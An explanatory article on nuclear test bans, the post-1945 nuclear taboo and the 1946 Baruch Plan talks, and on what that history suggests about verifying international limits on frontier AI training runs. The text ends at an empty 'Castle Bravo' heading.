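# Nuclear test bans and the legacy of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as models for verifiable limits on AI development

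## What were the nuclear test bans, and why do people compare them with limits on AI?

Nuclear test bans are treaties and declared halts under which states give up some or all of the explosions they use to develop nuclear weapons. The first halt began in 1958, and the first treaty followed in 1963. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. The background to all of them is the United States' destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two atomic bombs in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Some researchers now look to this history for guidance on artificial intelligence because rival powers limited the development of a dangerous technology and monitored one another's compliance.

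### What a nuclear test is and why states test

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, and the split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each split causes more than one other on average, the reaction is supercritical and grows exponentially. If each split causes two more, about eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, which takes roughly a millionth of a second.

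A nuclear test explosion produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The 1996 treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, but according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the negotiating record shows that the ban covers any nuclear yield above zero. The five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty take this to prohibit any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the ban. Laboratories may therefore still run subcritical experiments, in which they shock plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining reaction.

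Yield is the energy an explosion releases, given in tonnes, kilotons (thousands of tonnes) or megatons (millions of tonnes) of TNT. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official American list, puts the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb at 21. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The list also includes a 1957 safety experiment that yielded one gram, so a limit on test size has to be set somewhere in a range that spans a factor of fifteen trillion.

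Most tests were done to find out whether a new weapon design worked. Of the 1,149 American detonations, the Energy Department classes 890 as weapons-related. Another 100 measured what a nuclear blast does to military equipment, 88 checked weapon safety, 36 explored civilian uses such as excavation, 28 were joint tests with Britain, and seven were for research on detecting other countries' tests. The count excludes Hiroshima and Nagasaki because those bombs were dropped to end a war, not as experiments.

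States also test to check that existing weapons are reliable. Another motive, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing to run the 1996 treaty, is to display nuclear capability to other countries. North Korea's state news agency announced the country's January 2016 test as proof of a smaller hydrogen bomb. Outside experts doubted the claim, but publicity was clearly one purpose of the test.

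### The record from 1945 to 2026

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 nuclear tests worldwide, 528 of them in the atmosphere or under water and 1,528 underground. The United States carried out 1,030, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, Britain and China 45 each, North Korea six, India three and Pakistan two. Other counts differ slightly (the CTBTO's is 2,047), partly because states sometimes set off several devices at once, which can be counted as one test or several. The tally also leaves out a suspected explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979, which no government has officially declared a test.

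The dates below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* and the Energy Department's list. The latest ratification count comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

| Date | Event | Tests it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | First nuclear test, in New Mexico | None |
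| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None |
| 1958–61 | Moratorium by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain; Soviet tests resume in September 1961 | All, while it lasted |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT): signature on 5 August, in force from 10 October | Those in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) between the United States and the Soviet Union: signature on 3 July, in force from 11 December 1990 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons |
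| 1991–92 | Moratoria by the Soviet Union (October 1991), France (April 1992) and the United States (October 1992) | All, though France tested again in 1995–96 |
| 1996 | China's last test, on 29 July; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opens for signature on 24 September | All, once the treaty is in force |
| 1998 | India and Pakistan test in May | None |
| 2006–17 | North Korea's six tests, the last on 3 September 2017 | None |
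| Late 2026 | The CTBT has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, and still lacks nine ratifications it needs | All, by voluntary restraint |

The yearly test counts show that these limits had very different effects. After the PTBT, testing continued but mostly moved underground, and 1,456 of the 2,056 tests, about seven in ten, took place in 1964 or later. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. By contrast, there have been ten tests in the thirty years since the CTBT opened for signature, all by states that have not signed it.

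That restraint is under more strain in 2026 than it has been for decades. In October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan to resume testing, and the Council on Foreign Relations found eleven months later that no tests had followed. The United States has also accused Russia and China of secret tests. Both countries deny it, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, and no independent body has confirmed the accusation.

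### Moratoria, treaties, monitoring and verification

A moratorium is a declared halt that a state can end whenever it chooses. President Dwight Eisenhower announced the 1958 American moratorium on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also stop testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within the month. The 178 nuclear explosions in 1962 were the most in any year on record.

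A treaty adds a legal duty only once enough states have ratified it to bring it into force. Signing it expresses an intention, but states may still follow a treaty before it binds them. The TTBT waited sixteen years for ratification, yet the Federation of American Scientists records that both sides announced in 1976 that they would keep to its 150-kiloton limit. The CTBT has never been in force, but nearly every state behaves as if it were.

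Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a state is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping its agreement. The CTBT's International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, records seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. Governments add evidence from their own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments, known as national technical means. Once the treaty is in force, they will also be able to request an on-site inspection of the place where a violation may have happened.

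Even good monitoring may not settle whether a country has carried out a nuclear test. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Seismic stations registered something on the day of the alleged test, but the Arms Control Association considers the data inconclusive. The CTBTO can pass such data to its member states, but it has no formal authority to confirm that a nuclear test took place until the treaty enters into force.

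### Limits on use and limits on development

People often confuse two kinds of restraint that grew out of the events of 1945. The first is what scholars call the nuclear taboo, a claimed moral norm that makes using nuclear weapons seem illegitimate whatever their military value. The second is a limit on developing such weapons, which includes the test bans.

A state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons without refraining from using them in war, and vice versa. An official US analysis of the CTBT's first article, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, states that the treaty does not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war. American negotiators said repeatedly throughout the talks that any promise about use was outside the treaty's scope. On that reading, a state could comply with the CTBT and still bomb a city. States have also tested nuclear weapons without using them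 in war, as in 1962, when they set off 178 nuclear explosions.

The CTBT aims at "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", according to its preamble as quoted by the Arms Control Association, but it bans only nuclear explosions. As the United States interprets the treaty, states may still design, produce and rebuild warheads, run computer models and replace parts. A proposal to ban test preparations as well failed because delegations thought it unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. China wanted to keep peaceful nuclear explosions, but the treaty bans them too, because any nuclear explosion can teach a weapon designer something. The ban therefore applies to a physical event, whatever its stated purpose. Anyone who wants a similar limit on AI has to ask whether AI development includes a comparable event.

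### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model is a very large collection of numbers, which developers set through training. During training, a program processes huge quantities of text and other data, measures how far the model's output differs from the target, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs roughly 10^22 in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips perform about 10^26. Training at that scale requires data centres full of specialised hardware. The finished model needs far less hardware to run, and anyone who has it can copy it like any other file.

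In this comparison, a large training run corresponds to a test explosion. It is expensive, developers have so far found it hard to do without, and it happens at a particular place over a particular period. Advocates of pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development through company commitments, law or international agreement, want to know whether outsiders could monitor training runs as they monitor nuclear tests.

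Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the nuclear record and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no larger than those nuclear arms control had managed. The AI company Anthropic discussed agreed limits in a June 2026 essay. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that critics regard the whole analogy as an irrelevant distraction from the new rules AI needs, but he thinks parts of it hold.

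The comparison is easier to judge as three separate claims, since any one of them could be true while the others fail.

1. Horror at a weapon can restrain its use. The nuclear evidence is eighty-one years without another Hiroshima, and the difficulty is to tell how much of that is due to horror and how much to fear of retaliation. For AI there is a further problem. Nuclear weapons have one military purpose, while AI, as McNamara points out, reaches into nearly every part of society, so it is less clear which use the horror would attach to.

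2. A limit on development can be checked from outside. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can leave radioactive traces that instruments pick up in other countries. A training run does neither. Baker's proposal relies on mechanisms built into the chips themselves, and inspectors would have to visit data centres to confirm that nobody had removed or altered them. That is a good deal more intrusive than a seismometer across the border.

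3. Rivals can accept such a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1963, at the height of the Cold War, but at the price of leaving underground tests alone. When President Bill Clinton extended the American moratorium in 1993, he could say that the arsenal was safe and reliable and that there was no immediate need for more tests. By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand. The record may therefore show only that states give up an activity once they have learned most of what they wanted from it, and it is doubtful that any leading AI developer feels that way about training.

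## Did Hiroshima and Nagasaki create a norm against using nuclear weapons?

The atomic bombs killed an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 people immediately in Hiroshima and 35,000 to 40,000 in Nagasaki (Tannenwald, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, 2005). These ranges exclude people who died of burns, injuries or radiation sickness in the following months. Commonly cited totals up to the end of 1945 are about 140,000 for Hiroshima and 70,000 for Nagasaki. These totals are also rough, because the fires destroyed records and nobody knew exactly how many soldiers and conscripted workers were in either city.

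American firebombs had killed a comparable number of people in Tokyo in March 1945, between 80,000 and 100,000, and most American leaders thought of the atomic attacks as a continuation of the same bombing campaign. So the death toll alone can't explain why people later treated nuclear weapons as a separate class.

President Harry Truman had doubts sooner than most. A standing order of 25 July allowed the air force to drop further atomic bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman received reports and photographs of the damage and told the military not to drop another without his express authority. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". His feelings were mixed, however. In a letter of 11 August, quoted in an article in War on the Rocks, he wrote that nobody was more disturbed about the bombs than he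 was, but that Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners had greatly disturbed him too. Presidential control lasted. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept the decision to use them for the president alone.

### How people came to see the bomb differently

In August 1945, 85% of Americans told pollsters they approved of the bombings, according to Stanford News (2017). The early protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists.

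Radiation gave critics of the bomb a reason to compare it to poison gas. In June 1945, a group of scientists on the bomb project had already suggested in the Franck report that armies might come to avoid using the bomb, as they had mostly avoided gas in the Second World War after using it in the First. When news of radiation deaths came out of Japan after the surrender, officials in Washington saw the same parallel and disliked it, because President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly called gas "terrible and inhumane". The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, started a public relations campaign to play down radiation sickness.

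Occupation censors in Japan held back survivors' own accounts, so many Americans first read about the survivors in "Hiroshima", by the American reporter John Hersey, which filled an issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946. It followed six survivors, a clerk, a tailor's widow, two doctors, a priest and a Methodist minister, through the day of the bombing and the weeks after it. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima defied the occupation's rules and held the first rally to openly demand the abolition of the bomb. Survivors founded a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, in 1956, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024 for its members' testimony.

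It is hard to say how much all this changed opinion at the time. The American public stayed mostly untroubled until the 1950s, when fallout from hydrogen-bomb tests made people feel personally at risk. Testimony probably had more influence later, when the movement that followed drew on it, than when it first appeared.

American approval of the 1945 decision had fallen to slightly more than half by 1994. By 2015 it was 45%, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Greg Mitchell's *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945* quotes a 2025 survey in which 42% of Democrats called the bombings unjustified and 23% called them justified. But the survey experiments described below suggest that many people who disapprove of the 1945 bombings would still accept a nuclear bombing in a war that was going badly.

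### Tannenwald's account of the taboo

Tannenwald uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the moral belief that states should not use nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945, which could have many causes. She calls it a taboo and not just a norm because people associate breaking it with danger, as nobody knows what would follow if a state used even a small nuclear weapon. The taboo is unusual in that states may own the weapons and rehearse using them.

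In her account, the belief developed in four ways. First, scientists, churches and peace groups taught the public to see nuclear weapons as poisons as well as explosives. Second, Cold War rivalry contributed. The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on nuclear use in the 1940s and 1950s, and it had less to lose from one because its conventional army was larger. A communist-led peace council also started the Stockholm petition of 1950, which collected 500 million signatures. Third, individual leaders such as Truman held back for reasons of their own. Fourth, each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made the next strike look more like a break with custom, whatever the original reason for restraint.

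The United Nations helped to set atomic weapons apart from conventional ones. In 1948 one of its commissions defined a category of "weapons of mass destruction" that included atomic weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons.

The best evidence that leaders felt a norm against using nuclear weapons is that President Dwight Eisenhower's administration tried to get rid of it. In October 1953 the administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". That same month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the government had to "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". Tannenwald's 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* quotes Eisenhower as saying at a 1955 press conference that they should be "used just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". The campaign failed, and by May 1957 Dulles had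 conceded that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars. He expected that using them would make the United States look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier".

The US campaign against the norm suggests that the norm existed. It is also evidence against the view that powerful states write such rules for their own convenience, because the United States was the most powerful state at the time and wanted to get rid of this one.

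### Four American decisions

Tannenwald first made her argument in the article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), which examines four American wars. Only the war against Japan, in 1945, was fought before any taboo existed. A few officials had ethical doubts, including Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, who questioned dropping the bomb without warning, but strategic and domestic pressures outweighed them.

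During the Korean War, the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage and was suffering heavy losses, but Truman recoiled from using the bomb again. Some of Eisenhower's officials seriously discussed using it, and Eisenhower and Dulles saw hostile public opinion as an unwelcome constraint. After the war, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that fighting it without nuclear weapons had set a precedent.

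In Vietnam the enemy had no nuclear weapons, and American aircraft dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Dean Rusk, secretary of state for most of the 1960s, later wrote that a nuclear strike would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations". In 1972 President Richard Nixon talked to his adviser Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. Tannenwald argues that both men knew other people's beliefs ruled it out, even if neither man shared them.

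The 1991 Gulf War is the clearest test of the norm against using nuclear weapons. Iraq's troops were in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon would have killed few civilians, and Iraq could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States still used only conventional weapons.

Rusk seems to have held the moral belief himself. Dulles and Nixon didn't, but they held back because they expected others to condemn them. The norm restrained all three, but it restrains leaders who don't share the moral belief only as long as they expect condemnation. Tannenwald thinks the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation for non-use, but she doesn't claim that it is most of the explanation.

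### Explanations without a taboo

The usual explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945 is that leaders were deterred by the fear of nuclear retaliation. Deterrence explains the restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union well once each could destroy the other. It does not explain why the United States held back while it had a monopoly, why Britain did so in the Falklands in 1982, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan rather than use a nuclear weapon. Tannenwald also finds it puzzling that countries without nuclear weapons attacked countries that had them. China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina attacked Britain, and Iraq attacked Israel. Perhaps they expected their enemies not to use these weapons. A defender of deterrence can answer that Moscow backed North Korea and North Vietnam, so Washington could never be sure that a strike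 would go unanswered, but this argument is much weaker for Iraq in 1991.

The United States may have refrained from using nuclear weapons against Iraq simply because they weren't much use militarily. Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, recalled in his memoirs that a study he ordered showed it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division spread out in the desert. Four scientists who studied Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1967 had likewise found no decisive military advantage in using them there. If nuclear weapons were seldom the best option, it took little moral restraint not to use them.

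The neutron bomb fits this view badly. It produced less blast and heat and more radiation than other nuclear weapons, which made it seem more usable on a battlefield. Protesters objected to it for that reason in 1977–78, and President Jimmy Carter deferred its production.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, prefers to speak of a "tradition of nonuse". He thinks leaders hold back mainly out of prudence, because they worry that using a nuclear weapon would make it easier for others to do the same, perhaps against them. A tradition breaks down once somebody ignores it, but a true taboo can survive violations, as the taboo against child abuse survives many crimes. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo might outlive a single use, especially by terrorists or an outcast state. But she comes fairly close to Sagan's view when she concedes that it is more fragile than most taboos, because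 any violation would be very public and the society of states is small.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on strategy, explained why the line falls between using no nuclear weapons and using any. Two sides in a war may both want to keep it limited, but they need a limit that each can recognise without negotiating. "None" is clearer than "only small bombs" or "only at sea", which leave room for argument about what counts as small and what happens on the coast. Such a convention can serve everyone, including people who see nothing especially wicked about a nuclear weapon. Schelling used the same reasoning to oppose nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, which he thought would accustom the world to the bomb.

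Tannenwald objects that the line against any use of nuclear weapons was not a natural one. The Eisenhower administration spent years trying to draw it between large nuclear weapons and small ones instead. The two accounts are easy to combine, since Schelling explains why a line at zero use holds better than one that allows some use, and Tannenwald explains who established it.

### What the public would accept

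Researchers can use surveys to test whether the public would support a nuclear strike when the reasons for it are stronger than they were in the Gulf War. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a site in Syria where al-Qaeda was said to be building a nuclear weapon. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. Most opponents of the nuclear strike seemed to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is much closer to Sagan's tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

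In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated Truman's choice with Iran as the enemy. In 2015, a representative sample of Americans read about a war in which the United States could either launch a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports the main results. 56% preferred the nuclear strike. Among other respondents, who read about a conventional attack with the same death toll, 67% preferred the attack to the invasion. When the nuclear strike would kill two million civilians, 60% said they would approve of it.

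Both attacks kill the same number of people, so the gap between 56% and 67% is a rough measure of how many respondents objected to the weapon itself. Some did, but considerably fewer than one would expect if there were a taboo.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found more restraint than in 2015. The experiment presented versions of the Iran scenario to 2,957 Americans in September and October 2024, varying the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. When the scenario didn't mention military deaths, about one in seven respondents chose a nuclear strike. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50% chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36% chose one that would kill two million. Overall, respondents chose the ground war about 70% of the time. The difference from 2015 may not mean that Americans have changed, because the participants were paid volunteers from an online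 panel, split about equally between the parties, and not a representative sample.

For many of these people, support for using nuclear weapons depended on the alternatives. Among respondents who could choose only between the ground war and the strike that would kill two million, 27.6% chose the strike. With the smaller strike added as a third option, total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40%. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

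Americans are not obviously outliers. *Kettles of hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) extended the research to Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were open to nuclear use, and Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* points out that this was so even though the sample included Arab citizens, who tend to be more dovish. A Lawfare article arguing that the taboo is an illusion adds China to the countries where a majority or near-majority would back their own government's use of nuclear weapons when it brought an advantage. Smetana's *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* found that Russians had similar worries about nuclear and conventional strikes, with civilian casualties the top concern for both. Lauren Sukin of Oxford and her co-authors conclude more generally that publics do not hold categorical views about nuclear weapons.

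*Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (Peace Science Digest, 2022) summarises an experiment by Koch and Wells in which vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear attack lowered support for one, on both moral and selfish grounds. An explicit risk of retaliation also lowered support. The first result suggests that testimony like that of Hersey's six survivors can still reduce support for nuclear attacks, though anyone who can remember the bombings is now well over eighty.

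### What public opinion shows about leaders

Surveys in which the public approves a nuclear strike are weak evidence that a president would order one. Respondents spend a few minutes on an invented war and are not accountable for their answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that such scenarios are "stripped of real political stakes and context". The taboo Tannenwald describes also exists largely within governments, in officials' habits and in the plans they no longer draw up.

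The surveys are better evidence of how the public would react after a nuclear strike. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering the use of nuclear weapons, in a passage quoted by the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. If Dulles held back partly because he feared the public's reaction, his successors may have less to fear than he thought he did. Schwartz (2024) makes a similar argument about foreign opinion. He thinks policymakers are wrong to assume that a state's allies would strongly disapprove if it used nuclear weapons.

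Officials seem to pay attention to public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. The researchers varied how much public support a nuclear strike had. Higher support made participants significantly more willing to endorse first use against an enemy without nuclear weapons, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). It also changed their beliefs about whether national leaders would order a strike. None of the participants would have to give that order. Still, the result suggests that leaders who once saw public opinion as a reason to hold back could come to see it as permission to strike.

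### The norm since the invasion of Ukraine

President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022. That September he threatened to use all the means at Russia's disposal and said he was not bluffing. In November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use. Russia has used no nuclear weapon in the war, and other countries openly disapproved of the threats, including some that had not condemned the invasion. China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke out against nuclear threats in November 2022. The same month the G20, to which Russia belongs, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible.

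The threats do not seem to have made ordinary Russians more supportive of using nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed a representative sample after the invasion and found that support for nuclear use against NATO countries had stayed stable.

Deterrence and the limited military value of nuclear weapons explain Russia's restraint in Ukraine about as well as the taboo does. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia cannot be holding back for fear of a direct nuclear reply from Kyiv. But the United States warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and a long, dispersed front offers few good nuclear targets. In 2005 Tannenwald listed growing reliance on nuclear threats among the things that could weaken the taboo. By that standard the taboo is weaker than it was in 2021, even though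 no country has used nuclear weapons in war since Nagasaki.

### Restraint in use, growth in arsenals

The bombings made nuclear weapons both frightening and desirable. Joseph Stalin already had a small atomic programme in August 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put it under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, and gave it priority access to the country's resources. The American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

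The norm then strengthened while nuclear arsenals grew. Tannenwald writes that the taboo had largely prevailed by the beginning of the 1960s. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it reached about 31,000 warheads, and the world total came close to 70,000 in the 1980s.

The taboo never prohibited owning nuclear weapons, and deterrence requires states to keep them ready even if none intends to start a war. Tannenwald thinks the taboo made deterrence between the superpowers more stable, which, if anything, made large arsenals easier to accept. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, let it be known that he would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, yet the American stockpile peaked while he was in office.

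## Why did international control fail in 1946 and a partial test ban succeed in 1963?

In June 1946 the United States offered to hand the dangerous parts of its atomic industry to an international authority, and eventually to give up its bombs, if every other country accepted the same control. The Soviet Union refused. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The 1946 plan would have put foreign officials in charge of mines and factories inside the Soviet Union, whereas the 1963 treaty required no inspections or disarmament. That explains much of the difference, though the politics had also changed.

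### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the United States would need. The committee passed the job to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. They wrote what is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

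In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) considered and soon rejected outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Uranium goes through much the same processing for a power station as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owner meant to do with the product. They would also have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and know as much about the technology as the people they were watching. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium that bombs need, would take an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as meters and accounts. Barnard and his colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and they doubted that good scientists would want such "immense and dreary" work.

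The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run the mines, the refineries and every plant that made bomb material. Governments and companies could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. Inspectors would not need to judge intentions, because a uranium mine or separation plant under national control would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would also do its own weapons research so it could recognise new ways of cheating.

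This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium would control the whole field. The consultants also expected to be able to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make bombs from it, but this did not work as they hoped, and prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it.

The plan also had to allow for the system's collapse, so the authority would spread its plants among many countries. If governments then seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a large advantage.

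The harder problem was how to move from an American monopoly to international control. The consultants wanted to leave the order of the steps to the negotiators, because spelling it out implied distrust of Moscow, but Acheson's committee insisted on including it. One of its members, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home and the Soviet Union had not, so the Soviet Union would be the stronger power if the Americans gave up the bomb in one step. In the final version, the United States would release general scientific information first and the details of bomb construction last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. It set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants admitted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal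 Report* that any plan of this kind would hasten the end of the monopoly, but they thought it was ending anyway.

### Baruch and the veto

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept its proposed international authority but left more of the mining to private companies, and he added a demand that violators be punished.

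In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, now known as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The UN Charter lets any permanent member of the Security Council veto such penalties. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters because he thought there would be no time to argue. A government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

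Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Their argument seems right, but Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

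### Who would disarm first?

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a three-page text, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Measures to check compliance would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled Washington that the proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue of inspection.

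The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the whole system worked. Wallace compared Moscow to a card player whose only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and said Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have walked away at that point having given up very little.

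The Soviet position softened. In October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned his government that it appeared to oppose all verification. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote.

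On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) called the agreement historic and described the veto over punishments as the only major point still in dispute.

Later evidence makes hopes for international control in 1946 look far too optimistic. By October of that year, Stalin's crash bomb programme was more than a year old. That month a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

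American officials never seriously considered changing the main features of their plan. Many thought they had plenty of time. General Groves of the wartime bomb project guessed that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and the chemist James Conant guessed three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four years, and the UN suspended the talks three months later, in November 1949.

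### Could it have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about other powerful technologies, including AI. They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. Better-informed officials and a more tactful negotiator would probably not have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, a rough balance of military power, or leaders far more frightened of an arms race.

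By one account, the most stubborn obstacle was that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack by revealing where its bomb factories were. This fear was reasonable, because several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one.

Still, the United States officially offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the new weapon, the experience of a terrible war and the prestige of the atomic scientists. They warn that such support can be shallow. Some officials backed international control only on terms that required no sacrifice from the United States, and dropped it when the Soviet Union refused.

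The paper gives several reasons why AI might be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and its dangers may not become as visible as Hiroshima before governments have to act. Also, once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The paper also cautions that the nuclear history is a single case, with much better sources on the American side than on the Soviet one, so it is hard to say which obstacle mattered most. One obstacle had gone by 1963, because both countries had hydrogen bombs and neither had a monopoly to surrender.

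### Castle Bravo

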